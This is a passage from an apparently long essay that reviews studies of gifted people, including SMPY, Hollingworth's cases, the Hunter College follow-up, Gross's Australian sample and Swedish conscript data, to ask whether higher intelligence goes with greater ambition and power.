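Executives, hospital leaders and senior officials are more likely to control other people and large budgets. Together, these jobs were held by 5.7 percent of the top 1 percent men, 5.8 percent of the top 0.5 percent men and 5.7 percent of the profoundly gifted men. The close match is partly luck, because with only 263 profoundly gifted men, a true share anywhere between about 3.5 and 9 percent would fit the data. Still, the share of professors more than doubled over the same range of ability, and a similar increase in these jobs would be hard to reconcile with the figures. Among women, the shares were 4.6, 7.5 and 5.6 percent, though the last represents just four people.

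If abler men who tried for such posts were more likely to get them, the flat share could even mean that the most able men were less likely to try. Many may have preferred a university career, which leaves little time to run a hospital or a government department.

#### More executives, fewer officials

The best evidence for coupling in the table is the rise in the share of men holding Fortune 500 posts, from 0.6 to 1.2 to 3.0 percent. Profoundly gifted men were five times as likely to hold one as men in the top 1 percent. The comparison rests on eight men in the first group and four in the second, but chance alone would produce a gap this large only about once in 200 comparisons. A fluke is more likely than that figure suggests, because the table covers five kinds of post and any of them could have shown a large gap by chance.

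By contrast, the share of men in senior government posts fell from 3.0 to 2.1 to 0.8 percent. A gap as large as the one between the highest and lowest figures would occur by chance in about one in twenty comparisons. The category also starts at the second-highest grade of the main federal pay scale, and some people at that level are specialists who manage nobody.

Timing might explain both trends. The profoundly gifted men left college around 1990, shortly before the internet industry took off, so business may have appealed to them more than it did to men who had graduated a decade earlier. None of the 71 profoundly gifted women was a Fortune 500 executive, but this is very weak evidence of a difference between the sexes, because the men's rate would predict only about two.

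The number of executives also depends heavily on the definition. Lubinski, Benbow and Kell (2014), in *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females Four Decades Later*, reported that 2.3 percent of the two 1970s groups, about 38 people, were top executives at "name brand" or Fortune 500 companies. The narrower category in the table includes only 11 people from the same groups. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2015), who entered the study at age eleven, wrote in a blog post that he was stunned to find that the paper classed 15 percent of his own group as chief executives. He suspected that the category included self-employed people with their own businesses.

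A count limited to the largest companies will therefore miss many founders, owners and investors, some of whom have considerable power. Lubinski and Benbow list some unusual achievements by profoundly gifted people. One SMPY member had founded three companies, another had been a deputy assistant to an American president, and a third had put on 500 musical productions. In a similar sample from Duke University, one person had argued more than ten cases before the Supreme Court and another made over $100,000 a year playing poker.

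### Why do equally able people enter different fields?

A person's particular strengths help explain which career they choose. Lubinski and Benbow describe a group of 563 SMPY members in the top 1 percent who took tests of spatial ability (the ability to picture and rotate shapes) as well as the SAT. By age 48, 160 of them had published scholarly work or obtained a patent. Those who published in the humanities, law or social sciences had tended to be stronger in verbal than in spatial ability as children, while those with patents had tended to be stronger in spatial ability.

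The mathematics and verbal scores accounted for 10.5 percent of the variation in the kind of work these people produced, and spatial ability added another 7.5 percent. This is a good result for tests taken 35 years earlier, though it leaves most of the variation unexplained.

Knowing people's interests as well as their abilities improves predictions of what they will achieve. Bernstein, Lubinski and Benbow (2019) found that combinations of abilities and preferences at age thirteen predicted distinct forms of eminence 35 years later. People who stood out in a field tended to have an exaggerated version of that field's typical profile. An outstanding physicist, for instance, would probably lean even further towards mathematics and theory than other physicists.

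The same holds among the profoundly gifted, whose mathematics and verbal scores sometimes differed widely. Those who did creative work in literature had usually been stronger in verbal reasoning, and those who contributed to science and technology had usually been stronger in mathematics.

The choice of field affects how much power a successful career brings. A mathematician can reach the top of the profession with three doctoral students, while an equally successful executive may be responsible for 40,000 employees. The two could be equally intelligent and ambitious, and have such different amounts of power because they liked to work on different kinds of problems.

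### Did the most able earn much more?

The next table compares each group's median income with the national median for the same sex. The national medians are 2012 figures for the 1970s groups and 2017 figures for the others.

| Group | Median income | National median | Ratio | Working full time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1%, men | $140,000 | $51,000 | 2.7 | 89% |
| Top 1%, women | $80,000 | $40,000 | 2.0 | 69% |
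| Top 0.5%, men | $138,000 | $51,000 | 2.7 | 90% |
| Top 0.5%, women | $78,000 | $40,000 | 2.0 | 59% |
| Top 0.01%, men | $170,000 | $56,000 | 3.0 | 83% |
| Top 0.01%, women | $101,000 | $44,000 | 2.3 | 69% |
| Doctoral students, men | $150,000 | $56,000 | 2.7 | 94% |
| Doctoral students, women | $105,000 | $44,000 | 2.4 | 76% |

All the groups did well, but relative to the national median, the profoundly gifted men earned only about a tenth more than the top 1 percent men. The gap was wider among women working full time, whose median income was $101,000 in the top 1 percent group and $148,000 in the profoundly gifted group. After adjusting for the rise in the national median, the profoundly gifted women earned about a third more. However, only about 49 of them worked full time, and they had entered the labour market later, when more well-paid careers were open to women.

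Median incomes don't show how much the highest earners make. Gelman was puzzled that the cutoff for the best-paid 1 percent of the 249 married men in his group seemed to be only $400,000 a year. Lubinski, Benbow and Kell later corrected the label to the top 10 percent. So around 25 of those men earned at least that much, and large incomes were fairly common even though the typical member of the group earned far less.

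Income rose with ability within the top 1 percent. Lubinski and Benbow divided more than 2,300 SMPY members into quarters by their childhood SAT scores. Members of the highest quarter were more likely than those in the lowest to be among the top 5 percent of American earners by their mid-thirties.

Income is weak evidence of how much people want money, because employers pay for scarce skills whether or not the people who have them care about pay. Income also depends on choices people make for other reasons. When SMPY studied nearly 2,000 members of its 1970s groups at age 33, the difference in income between men and women disappeared once researchers accounted for occupation and working hours. A profoundly gifted woman who becomes a professor will usually earn less than one who joins a hedge fund, and the gap mostly reflects the kind of work they preferred.

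### Did they work harder?

Hours of work measure effort more directly than income does, and among men they provide no evidence that drive rises with ability. Men in the two 1970s groups reported spending an average of 51 hours a week on work and career development over the previous fifteen years, while profoundly gifted men reported 48.3. The profoundly gifted men were also less likely to be working full time when surveyed, perhaps partly because some could already afford to stop.

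Women in the 1970s groups worked 40 hours a week, while profoundly gifted women worked 43.6. Greater ability could explain the longer hours, but so could the wider opportunities open to women born later. The difference in hours between men and women of the same ability was larger than any difference between ability levels. People don't remember past working hours precisely, but there is no obvious reason why the profoundly gifted would have underestimated theirs more than others did.

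SMPY also asked members the most hours they would work each week if they had their ideal job. This question is useful because a person may work 60 hours to keep a job they dislike, or 30 because they can't find a better one. In the 1970s groups, 7 percent of men and 30 percent of women were unwilling to work 40 hours. Among the profoundly gifted, under 10 percent of men and about 25 percent of women were unwilling. Their level of ability is a hundred times rarer, but almost the same share of them wanted less than a standard working week.

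### What did they say they wanted?

Members also rated the importance of dozens of aims, including a high income, making an impact and being able to take risks at work. Comparing each group's average ratings would be the most direct test of whether goals change with ability. SMPY has put descriptive figures for these items in an online archive, but its published articles focus on differences between men and women. Gelman complained about this in 2015. He wanted to know how many of his fellow participants thought society should invest in their ideas because those ideas mattered more than other people's, but the paper reported only that men agreed more strongly than women, by about 0.3 standard deviations.

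The differences between the sexes still show how much goals can vary among people of similar ability. Men rated full-time work, income, impact and career success more highly than women did. They also cared more about taking risks and being paid for performance, according to Stewart-Williams's summary of the results in *Sex Differences in Work Preferences*. Women gave higher ratings to part-time work, close relationships, family and community. Improving the human condition and developing intellectual interests mattered about equally to both.

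This pattern hardly changed with ability. Across all the items, the sex differences among the profoundly gifted correlated at .75 to .77 with those in the 1970s groups. The pattern also resembles the one among less exceptional people. In the *Scientific American* article *Super-Gifted Boys Choose Higher-Powered, Higher-Paying Careers Than Female Peers*, the psychologist Diane Halpern said that the data from these brilliant women looked like data from any group of high-achieving women.

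So very high intelligence does not remove whatever leads men and women to different priorities, whether that is upbringing, the division of work at home or something innate. This is evidence against the idea that people's priorities converge as they become more intelligent. It can't rule out that profoundly gifted men and women both want income and influence more than their counterparts in the top 1 percent, because the difference between the sexes would stay the same if both ratings rose equally.

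#### Family and work

Members also answered some questions in their own words, and these results do allow a comparison between groups. When asked what made their lives worth living, 68 percent of profoundly gifted men mentioned family and 18 percent mentioned work. The figures were 60 and 12 percent for men in the top 1 percent, and 60 and 20 percent for men in the top 0.5 percent. Profoundly gifted women mentioned family (75 percent) and work (25 percent) more often than women in the other two groups chosen in childhood, but women in all three groups mentioned family more often than work.

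Work and family both have a slightly larger place in the answers of the profoundly gifted than in those of the top 1 percent, so the balance between them changes little. One exception is what members were proudest of. Among profoundly gifted women, 49 percent named family and 37 percent named work, the closest any group came to naming the two equally often.

Members may have mentioned family partly because it is the conventional answer, and someone who sincerely puts family first may still spend 60 hours a week trying to become chief executive. SMPY's judges sorted the answers into work, family, both or other, with no separate category for wealth or influence, so a man who wanted to build a business empire for his children might well have counted under family. The answers are good evidence that few of these people regard a career as the main point of their lives, but they don't show how much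 power members would also like to have.

### Can commitment make up for lower ability?

The doctoral students show how far people can go with less exceptional scores. Their ability was closer to that of the top 0.5 percent group than to that of the profoundly gifted. But SMPY selected them in their twenties, after they had been admitted to leading programmes, which generally takes strong scientific interests and years of good work as well as ability.

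SMPY began comparing these two groups well before they turned fifty. Its twenty-year follow-up, *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades* (Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, 2006), compared 380 profoundly gifted people with 586 of the graduate students. By fifty, almost the same share of each group held high-impact posts. Among the former graduate students, 19.6 percent of the men and 18.1 percent of the women did, compared with 19.8 and 19.7 percent of the profoundly gifted men and women.

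The doctoral students worked slightly longer hours, averaging 50.4 a week for men and 44.2 for women, and more of them worked full time. So interest and persistence seem able to make up for a large difference in ability, at least for reaching positions like these.

The comparison is not quite fair to the profoundly gifted, because SMPY knew only their scores when they were twelve. Some later lost interest in academic work, fell ill or chose a quieter life. People who had done so early were no longer candidates by the time SMPY recruited the doctoral students. The doctoral students were also already on the usual path to a professorship, the largest category in the count. Equal results at fifty therefore don't show how many SAT points a given amount of commitment can make up for.

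The executives in this group also fit poorly with a simple link between ability and power. Eleven of the 255 women, or 4.3 percent, held top posts at Fortune 500 companies, the highest rate in the table. SMPY had chosen these women for their promise in science, and they had lower test scores than the profoundly gifted women, none of whom held such a post.

### Did future leaders want power more?

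*Who Shines Most Among the Brightest?* (McCabe, Lubinski and Benbow, 2020) compared 152 members of the doctoral group who later became leaders in science and technology with 562 classmates who did not. All of them had described their values, personality and working preferences at about age 25, so their later success couldn't have influenced their answers.

The leaders scored only slightly higher on the graduate admissions test, and the differences were not statistically significant. This is only weak evidence that ability made no difference, because many students in both groups scored near the maximum, especially in mathematics.

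Their interest in power was no higher either. The students had taken the Study of Values, a questionnaire in which people divide a fixed number of points among six kinds of value, for an average of 40 each. On "political" value, which is an interest in power, male leaders averaged 39.95 and other men 39.92, while female leaders averaged 37.02 and other women 36.45. Only 10 percent of the male leaders put power first, while 55 percent put theory first. Among the female leaders, the figures were 5 and 36 percent. Leaders of both sexes also gave economic values slightly fewer points than their classmates did.

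This kind of questionnaire measures the relative importance of a person's values, but not their overall strength. A student who cared intensely about both theory and power might get the same political score as one who cared mildly about both. Still, McCabe and colleagues' result is hard to reconcile with the idea that future leaders stood out by putting power ahead of other things.

The personality test gave a different result. It measured dominance, defined as seeking to lead groups or to influence and control other people. Male leaders scored 0.35 standard deviations higher than other men, which means that the typical male leader was more dominant than about 64 percent of the other men. Female leaders scored 0.39 standard deviations higher than other women. Leaders of both sexes were also more self-confident, and male leaders had a stronger wish to achieve something that others would recognise.

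The future leaders may have readily taken charge without valuing power for its own sake, which would reconcile the two results. For example, a confident student who wants an experiment done properly may end up directing it. But the definition of dominance includes wanting to lead, so the power motive may explain part of the difference, and the Study of Values may have failed to measure it.

The students' working preferences suggest that the work itself was a strong motive. McCabe and colleagues looked for the combinations of preferences that best distinguished leaders from others and men from women. One combination, called "autonomy, commitment and striving", involved wanting challenging work and new things to learn, and not minding a week of more than 50 or 60 hours. Preferences for promotion opportunities, an administrative position and the chance to exercise leadership correlated only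 .04, .03 and .09 with it.

These preferences changed with age. *The Work Life Preferences of Highly Talented Men and Women*, from the Institute for Family Studies, describes a 2009 study in which Ferriman, Lubinski and Benbow surveyed more than 500 of the doctoral students again ten years later. At 35, they cared more about opportunities to lead and merit-based pay than they had at 25. Their intelligence can hardly have changed much in that time, but their circumstances had. A graduate student can do good research alone, but a scientist of 35 may need a laboratory, a budget and assistants to pursue the same question. Wanting to lead for that reason would be a human case of instrumental convergence. But the ratings would look the same if these scientists had simply found that they enjoyed being in charge.

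## What do the most extreme cases show?

Most children who scored above 160 or 180 on IQ tests became scholars or professionals, or led fairly ordinary lives, and few seem to have pursued power. The studies of these children are all smaller than SMPY's profoundly gifted group, and the scores are less exact than they look. But the studies describe individual lives in enough detail to show what besides ability may have shaped a person's ambition.

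### What became of the highest scorers?

In 1916 Hollingworth, a psychologist at Teachers College in New York, wanted to show her class on mental deficiency a bright child for contrast. A teacher suggested an eight-year-old boy, who reached the top of the Stanford-Binet with an IQ of at least 187. She then spent 23 years looking for others like him in and around New York, and found twelve children with IQs of 180 or above, eight boys (including him) and four girls (Hollingworth, 1942, *Children Above 180 IQ Stanford-Binet*).

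She died in 1939, before she could study them as adults, and her husband finished the book from her files. The book follows only four of the twelve into a career. The boy from 1916, Child E, became a theologian and a leading figure in his field. Child C became a doctor despite his family's poverty. Child D was an industrial chemist when he died at 28. Child F, who used to skip school to go to the public library and to chess tournaments, turned from science to law and also died young. None of them obviously pursued wealth or office, but four careers, two of them cut short, are too little evidence to show how common that is.

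The files on Child L, who scored about 200, contain more evidence about motives. He was apparently forceful but did not want a job in charge of people. His answers to a personality questionnaire in high school showed that he tended to dominate face to face. On a test of vocational interests, he scored low for most jobs that involve large groups of people, such as personnel manager or sales manager, and his first choice was to teach mathematics at a college.

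Hollingworth also gave that personality questionnaire to 55 young people, aged about eighteen, whose childhood IQs had ranged from 135 to 190. The 36 boys scored about 0.6 standard deviations above male college students on dominance. That gap is better evidence for coupling than anything in the twelve case histories, and it is larger than the correlation of .11 from Stanek and Ones would predict. The 19 girls scored only about 0.2 standard deviations above female students, which could easily be chance. The sample was small, nearly everyone in it was Jewish, and the senior investigator had known them all since childhood. High scorers did very different things with their independence. One left a job in New York's financial district to sail round the world as an ordinary seaman, then returned to the same job.

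In 1984, the psychologist David Feldman used Terman's files to make a more direct comparison between the 26 participants with IQs above 180 and another 26 chosen at random from the whole study, whose IQs averaged about 150. *Extreme Precocity* (Feldman and Morelock, 2003) reports that the higher group was slightly more successful. It included an internationally known psychologist, a celebrated landscape architect and a judge, but nobody who had transformed a field. Nautilus' *Your IQ Matters Less Than You Think* adds that some of the women above 180 never pursued a career, in a generation that expected women to keep house.

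The two groups were about equally content. The World Database of Happiness's *Correlational findings* lists 74 percent of the men with IQs above 180 as satisfied, compared with 68 percent of the other men, a difference of one or two people.

Samples of 26 can easily miss a real difference. If 20 percent of the ordinary gifted group reached some prominent position and the true rate for people with IQs above 180 were 40 percent, a comparison of this size would find a statistically significant difference only about a third of the time. Feldman's result therefore counts against the idea that people above 180 achieve at an entirely different level, but it does not rule out a substantial advantage.

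The largest group comes from Hunter College Elementary School in New York, which admitted children at about five based on an IQ test. Subotnik, Kassan, Summers and Wasser (1993) surveyed people who had attended between 1948 and 1960 and were in or near their forties in 1988. Their book, *Genius Revisited*, covers 210 of roughly 600 former pupils, with a mean childhood IQ of 157. Over 80 percent had at least a master's degree. Among the men, about 20 percent were lawyers, 18 percent doctors and 16 percent professors.

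Subotnik and her colleagues had hoped for more, but reported "no superstars". Many former pupils, especially women, had deliberately avoided the most demanding careers to leave time for the rest of their lives. Their choice is evidence about goals, because they had the education to compete for higher positions and said they preferred not to. But two-thirds of the former pupils are missing from the survey. The school had only their parents' old addresses, which the researchers checked against the Manhattan phone book, so pupils whose families had moved away were harder to find.

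### How high were the scores?

The absence of superstars at Hunter may say little about people of extreme ability, because many of the pupils probably weren't extreme by the time they grew up. *Genius Revisited Revisited*, an essay on the Hunter study, points out that IQ at five correlates only about .5 to .6 with adult IQ. Some five-year-olds score very high because they develop early, sit still for the examiner or have a lucky day. If a child comes from a population with average *m* and the correlation is *r*, the best guess at the adult score is

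adult IQ ≈ *m* + *r* × (childhood IQ − *m*).

A Hunter pupil with a childhood score of 157 would be expected to score about 133 as an adult, if the correlation between the two scores is .5 and the population average is 110, as the essay assumes for the mostly Jewish pupils. With an average of 100, the expected adult score is about 128. By either estimate, the typical Hunter pupil's intelligence as an adult was high but fairly common.

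Scores from slightly later in childhood seem to be more stable. Hollingworth reports on 116 children who had tested in the top 1 percent at ages seven to nine. Ten years later, 82 percent of them scored as high as the top 1 percent of American military draftees. The draftees were probably an easy standard, since many had little schooling, but the result still seems too strong for a correlation as low as .5.

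Individual IQ scores near the top of the range can change a lot between tests. Child K scored 143 at six, probably when tested in front of a class, and close to 180 at eight. A girl whom Feldman and Morelock call Jennie went from 148 to 176 in less than a year, before she was five. A study that admits only children above 180 might have accepted or rejected either child, depending on when they were tested.

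The scale is also doubtful for scores this high. The old Stanford-Binet scored children by mental age, and one Australian boy had a mental age of 22 just before he turned eleven, which gives an IQ of about 201. But average test performance stops rising around the end of the teens, so no set of problems distinguishes the average 22-year-old from the average 19-year-old, and a mental age of 22 is an extrapolation.

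Modern tests instead compare a child with others of the same age, and set one standard deviation equal to 15 points. A score of 160 should then occur in about one in 30,000 children. A publisher might set the norms by testing 2,000 children, and most likely none of them would be that able, so the top of the scale depends on an assumption about the shape of the distribution of scores.

The estimated rarity of Child E's score depends heavily on such assumptions. Terman's original figures implied a standard deviation of about 12 points, and a bell curve with that spread would make a score of 187 rarer than one in a trillion. The larger sample for the 1937 revision implied a standard deviation of about 16, which makes the score about one in 20 million. Hollingworth put him at one in a million. Even with the wider spread, if seven million children had grown up around New York during her search,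 only about three should have scored 180 or more. She found twelve, even though her search was only sometimes systematic and never exhaustive, so the old test evidently inflated scores at the top of the range.

All this makes it harder to detect any relation between ability and ambition above an IQ of 160. If two children with IQs of 165 and 185 differ mainly in how early they developed, we would expect their adult goals to be similar even if intelligence did affect ambition.

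### Could school have shaped what they wanted?

A child who is far ahead of the class has an unusual upbringing as well as an unusual mind, and either could affect ambition. The fullest evidence comes from *Exceptionally Gifted Children* (Gross, 2006), which followed 60 Australians with IQs of 160 or more for over twenty years. Most were in their mid to late twenties when Gross reported, so their careers had hardly begun. She grouped them by acceleration, meaning how far their schools had let them move ahead of their age group.

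| Acceleration | People | Education | Friendships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years or more | 17 | Almost all took PhDs | All formed lasting friendships |
| Two years | 5 | Two PhDs, three research honours degrees | Mostly satisfactory |
| One year | 5 | Most stopped after a first degree | Two had severe difficulties |
| None | 33 | Two left high school, several left university | Several had serious, lasting difficulties |

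Everyone in the table had an extremely high score, but their aims as young adults differed greatly. If the schools caused even part of this difference, someone who met only members of the last group could mistake the effects of a bad school for the natural preferences of brilliant people.

Exceptionally gifted children may end up with modest ambitions for several reasons. Many of the children learned to hide their ability so that others would accept them. A boy called Ian, who read like a twelve-year-old before he was six, developed what he called a "camouflage vocabulary" copied from his classmates. A child who is rejected for every visible success may stop aiming for it. Others had never met work that required effort, and Gross thinks this explains why those who skipped only one year tended to choose undemanding degrees, because they had no idea how much they could do.

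Isolation could also reduce a person's chances of leading and their desire to lead. Hollingworth thought an IQ of roughly 125 to 155 was best for leadership and personal happiness, because children in that range were intelligent enough to win other children's confidence but could still be understood by them. She wrote that children above 170 had to contend with loneliness throughout their youth. Some also came to despise the adults in charge of them, and since people usually have to take orders before they can give them, that attitude could close off a career. Hollingworth was an experienced observer, but she measured none of these links. Her account would explain why some geniuses are unambitious without assuming that intelligence directly weakens the desire for power.

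Bad treatment might instead spur achievement. In the foreword to *Genius Revisited*, James Gallagher asks whether the mathematician Norbert Wiener, whose father was domineering, would have achieved as much after a happier childhood. The Hunter pupils, by contrast, remembered their school fondly.

#### Did acceleration cause the better results?

Gross believes that acceleration made the difference and that all 60 children would have benefited from it. But the schools did not pick children for acceleration at random. They favoured mathematics, where a gifted child soon runs out of work and a teacher can easily see what should come next. They also favoured children who already fitted in. Those who skipped three or more years included a football captain and a professional actress, while Ian, whose passion was map-making, spent his first five years of school with children of his own age. Sociable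 children with helpful teachers would probably have made more friends and gone further in education even without acceleration.

The way children entered the study may have widened the gap. Some came through psychologists, and one girl came through the psychiatrist treating her for severe depression after eight years with her age group. If children who had not been moved up were especially likely to come to Gross's attention when they were unhappy, her last group would look worse than such children generally do.

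Changes within one child's life are more persuasive. Several children said their loneliness ended after they skipped a grade. One, Anna, described her first two years at school as "a slow death" and said she made her first friends after moving up. A sociable temperament does not easily explain such an abrupt change, though these accounts rely on memory, and some children would have found friends with time.

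Larger or better matched comparisons find smaller effects. Janos's *A Fifty-Year Follow-up of Terman's Youngest College Students and IQ-Matched Agemates* (1987) compared the 19 youngest students in Terman's group with others of about the same age and IQ. The young students won more honours, and by 1940 more of them had been rated high achievers, but this second difference had disappeared by 1960. Janos found no difference in psychological and social adjustment. Vanderbilt University's *Academic acceleration has no negative long-term effects on the psychological well-being* (2020) reports that the amount of acceleration among SMPY participants was unrelated to their well-being at fifty.

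These results make a large general benefit unlikely, but they don't rule out one for Gross's children, who had higher scores than most of Terman's and attended schools much more reluctant to move anyone up a grade. A third of Terman's group had skipped at least one grade by the end of high school, so those who advanced more slowly were less likely to be stuck with work they had mastered years before. Gross's study shows that people with equally extreme scores can want very different things at 25, but it doesn't show how much of the difference their schools produced.

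### Two famous lives

People who argue about genius and power more often cite famous individuals than studies, and the examples can support either side.

William James Sidis entered Harvard in 1909, aged eleven, and a few months later lectured to its mathematical club on four-dimensional bodies. His father, a psychologist, had publicised his education, and newspapers followed him closely. He graduated at sixteen and told reporters that he wanted to live in seclusion. He taught briefly in Texas, left law school without a degree, and was arrested at a socialist march in 1919. He then took a series of clerical jobs and used a pseudonym to publish a book on collecting streetcar transfers. When *The New Yorker* described his life in 1937, he sued for invasion of privacy. An appeals court ruled against him in 1940, and he died four years later at 46.

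Sidis clearly didn't want fame or rank. But he had political aims and kept writing, and reporters had pursued him since childhood, so he had good reason to avoid attention however ambitious he was by nature. His upbringing could explain his life at least as well as his intelligence could.

John von Neumann, born in Budapest in 1903, was also a prodigy, and became one of the most important mathematicians of his century. He joined the atomic bomb project at Los Alamos as a consultant in 1943, worked on the design of the plutonium bomb, and sat on the committee that recommended Japanese cities as targets. In 1953 and 1954 he led a panel that urged the US Air Force to build long-range nuclear missiles. From 1955 until his death in 1957 he served on the five-member Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the country's nuclear weapons programme.

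Von Neumann is a clear counterexample to the claim that great scientists stay away from power, but his motives are harder to establish. He was fiercely anti-communist and thought American military strength essential, so he had a political reason to want influence over weapons. His government connections also helped pay for the computer he wanted to build at Princeton. But his friend Stanislaw Ulam, another mathematician, recalled in his memoirs that von Neumann admired people who could influence events. He may have wanted power both for what it helped him achieve and because he liked having it.

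Neither man has a reliable IQ score. The figure of 250 to 300 often given for Sidis comes from a book published after his death, which repeated his sister's account of a test. Nautilus raises the possibility of estimating the childhood IQs of obvious geniuses from their biographies. That would be close to circular, since biographers look for early signs of brilliance in people who later became famous.

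Fame also distorts any attempt to judge ambition from well-known people, including the common use of Einstein as an example of a genius who didn't seek power. If 100 of 1,000 equally brilliant people want influence, and one in ten of them becomes famous compared with one in a hundred of the other 900, the group will produce 10 famous people who wanted influence and 9 who didn't. Influence-seekers will then be more than half of the famous people, despite being only a tenth of the group.

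Among scientists the bias could run the other way, because committee work takes time away from the discoveries that make a scientist famous. Sidis is remembered as a recluse only because newspapers had made him famous at eleven. An equally gifted clerk who had never lectured at Harvard would not appear on any list of extreme cases.

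## Do the most intelligent people end up with power?

Very intelligent people are more likely than others to hold powerful posts, but few ever do, and most powerful people score only moderately above average on intelligence tests. The best evidence comes from Sweden, where the armed forces tested nearly every young man for decades and government registers record what became of them.

### How one set of figures supports opposite conclusions

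Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018), in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, matched the test scores of 1.27 million men born between 1951 and 1978 to a register of company chief executives for 2004 to 2010. The men took the tests at about eighteen, before their careers could affect the scores. The cognitive test covered reasoning, vocabulary, spatial problems and technical understanding, and the armed forces sorted the results into nine bands. The top band contained 4.2 percent of the men, or about 53,000, with IQs of roughly 126 or more.

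During those seven years, 148 of the men ran a large company, meaning one with assets of more than 10 billion kronor (about $1.3 billion). Only about 25 of them came from the top band. This seems to suggest that high intelligence has little to do with power.

But brilliant people are rare, as we saw, so a count of the powerful will include few of them in any case. To find out how often they become powerful, we have to start from the 53,000 men and not from the 148. The chance that a man in the top band ran a large company was

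25 / 53,000 ≈ 1 in 2,100,

while for all the other men it was

123 / 1,215,000 ≈ 1 in 9,900.

Men in the top band were therefore between four and five times as likely as other men to run a large company. They supplied only a sixth of the executives because other men outnumbered them by 23 to 1. People who believe that greater intelligence brings greater ambition can cite the higher likelihood, while critics can correctly point out that almost no brilliant men run large companies.

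The next table, calculated from the same data, shows how common several occupations were among all the men and among those in the top band.

| Position | All men | Top-band men | Times as common in top band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.7% | 5.0% | 6.7 |
| Engineer | 3.1% | 14.3% | 4.6 |
| Chief executive, large company | 0.01% | 0.05% | 4.0 |
| Lawyer | 0.5% | 1.1% | 2.3 |
| Chief executive, any company | 2.1% | 3.6% | 1.8 |

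About 7,600 of the top-band men were engineers and 2,600 were doctors, compared with 1,900 who ran a company of any size. Three-quarters of those 1,900 ran small companies, with assets under 100 million kronor. Highly able men thus went into technical and medical careers much more often than they ran an organisation. Similarly, in SMPY, high ability was more clearly associated with professorships than with executive or government posts.

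### What else do chief executives have?

The median chief executive of a large company scored higher than 83 percent of men on the cognitive test. Fewer than one in five of these chief executives scored in the top 5 percent.

Large-company executives stood out more on what Adams and colleagues call noncognitive ability than on the cognitive test. A military psychologist interviewed each conscript and gave him a high score if he was outgoing, independent, persistent and emotionally stable, showed initiative and was willing to take responsibility. The median large-company executive scored higher on this interview than 92 percent of men. Doctors averaged slightly higher than these executives on the cognitive test (7.5 against 7.2 on the nine-point scale) but a point lower on the interview.

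Height helped too, and the median executive was taller than 74 percent of men. Adams and colleagues combined the three traits, weighting each by how well it predicted becoming a chief executive. Noncognitive ability got 58 percent of the weight, cognitive ability 31 percent and height 12 percent, so an extra centimetre counted about as much as 0.9 of an IQ point. On this combined measure, the median large-company executive scored higher than 95 percent of men.

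Even so, more than 60,000 men had a better combination of traits than the median executive, and almost none of them ran a large company in those seven years. Adams and colleagues conclude that the traits may be necessary but are not sufficient. They also doubt that these men simply didn't want the job, because about 18,000 of them were company managers, including 3,610 who already ran smaller companies.

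The number of able men who missed out is weaker evidence than it seems. There were only 148 posts, so about 60,000 of these men would have gone without one even if company boards had chosen only from this group. Some of the men were also only 26 when the period began, and a man who took over a large company after it ended, in 2012 for example, would still count as having missed out.

The link is quite strong when we compare men's chances of reaching these posts instead of looking at who holds them. Half of the large-company executives came from the top 5 percent on the combined measure, so a man in that group was about 19 times as likely to run a large company as a man outside it. For the top 5 percent on cognitive ability alone, he was about four times as likely. Intelligence is an advantage, but a far greater one for someone who also impresses an interviewer.

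The interview score reflects a willingness to take responsibility and a habit of taking the initiative, which are closer to ambition than to charm. A psychologist could see these traits in a conscript years before he applied for any job. The score may predict who becomes an executive partly because boards like people with these traits and partly because such people seek the posts.

### Are politicians more intelligent than the people they represent?

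In *Who Becomes a Politician?*, Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017) linked scores from the same military tests to records of everyone who stood for Sweden's parliament or a municipal council between 1982 and 2010, including those who lost. Only men took the tests, so the study has no cognitive scores for female politicians.

The table gives average scores in 2011 on a nine-point scale. The leadership score comes from a psychologist's interview covering social maturity, energy, intensity and emotional stability. The average Swedish man scored about 5.1 on the cognitive test and 5.3 for leadership.

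| Group | Cognitive score | Leadership score |
|---|---|---|
| Council candidates who lost | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Municipal councillors | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Academic political scientists | 6.8 | 5.8 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 |
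| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 |

Cognitive and leadership scores both rise with each step up in politics. Across the elections from 1991 to 2010, members of parliament averaged 0.84 standard deviations above the population mean on the cognitive test, equivalent to an IQ of about 113. Political scientists scored higher than politicians on the cognitive test, but had much lower leadership scores than mayors or members of parliament.

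The two scores are not fully independent. Only men who scored at least 5 on the cognitive test got the leadership interview, and the psychologist saw the test result beforehand. An interviewer who knows that a young man is clever may well judge him more mature. But the correlation between the scores is only .34, and the academics show that the two can differ widely.

Intelligent people might also reach office because they tend to come from well-connected families. To check this, Dal Bó and colleagues compared elected politicians with their own brothers, who grew up in the same homes. On the cognitive test, the politicians outscored the population by about 7 IQ points and their brothers by about 5, so their lead over their brothers was 70 percent as large. For leadership, it was 78 percent as large. Family advantages therefore explain only a minority of the difference. The fathers of municipal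 councillors were also spread almost evenly across the income distribution, while the fathers of doctors and chief executives tended to be well paid.

#### Who stood, and whom the parties chose

Because the records include losing candidates, we can estimate how much of the politicians' advantage came from the decision to stand. Across these elections, winners and losers together averaged about 5.7 on the cognitive test. This was roughly 0.3 standard deviations above the population, a little over a third of the advantage that members of parliament had. The rest appeared later, as parties decided whom to promote and candidates decided whether to carry on.

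Swedish voters mainly choose between party lists, so a candidate's place on the list usually determines whether they are elected. Dal Bó and colleagues found that candidates at the top of local lists scored higher, on average, than those at every lower rank. Swedish parties evidently reward intelligence, or something that goes with it.

Money can't be the main reason able people stood for the councils, because most councillors keep their ordinary jobs and are paid only for meetings. Even in parties with almost no chance of winning a full-time post, politicians scored well above the local population. Dal Bó and colleagues think this requires a strong intrinsic motive to serve. That motive could be an interest in schools and roads or a liking for influence, and we can't tell which from the test scores.

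Pay still seems to matter for the higher posts. Leading politicians were more able in municipalities where the mayor earned more relative to local people. Politicians also stood out less from others in their occupation when pay in that occupation rose steeply with age. Apparently some able people would take office if it paid enough, but would otherwise lose too much income by leaving their careers.

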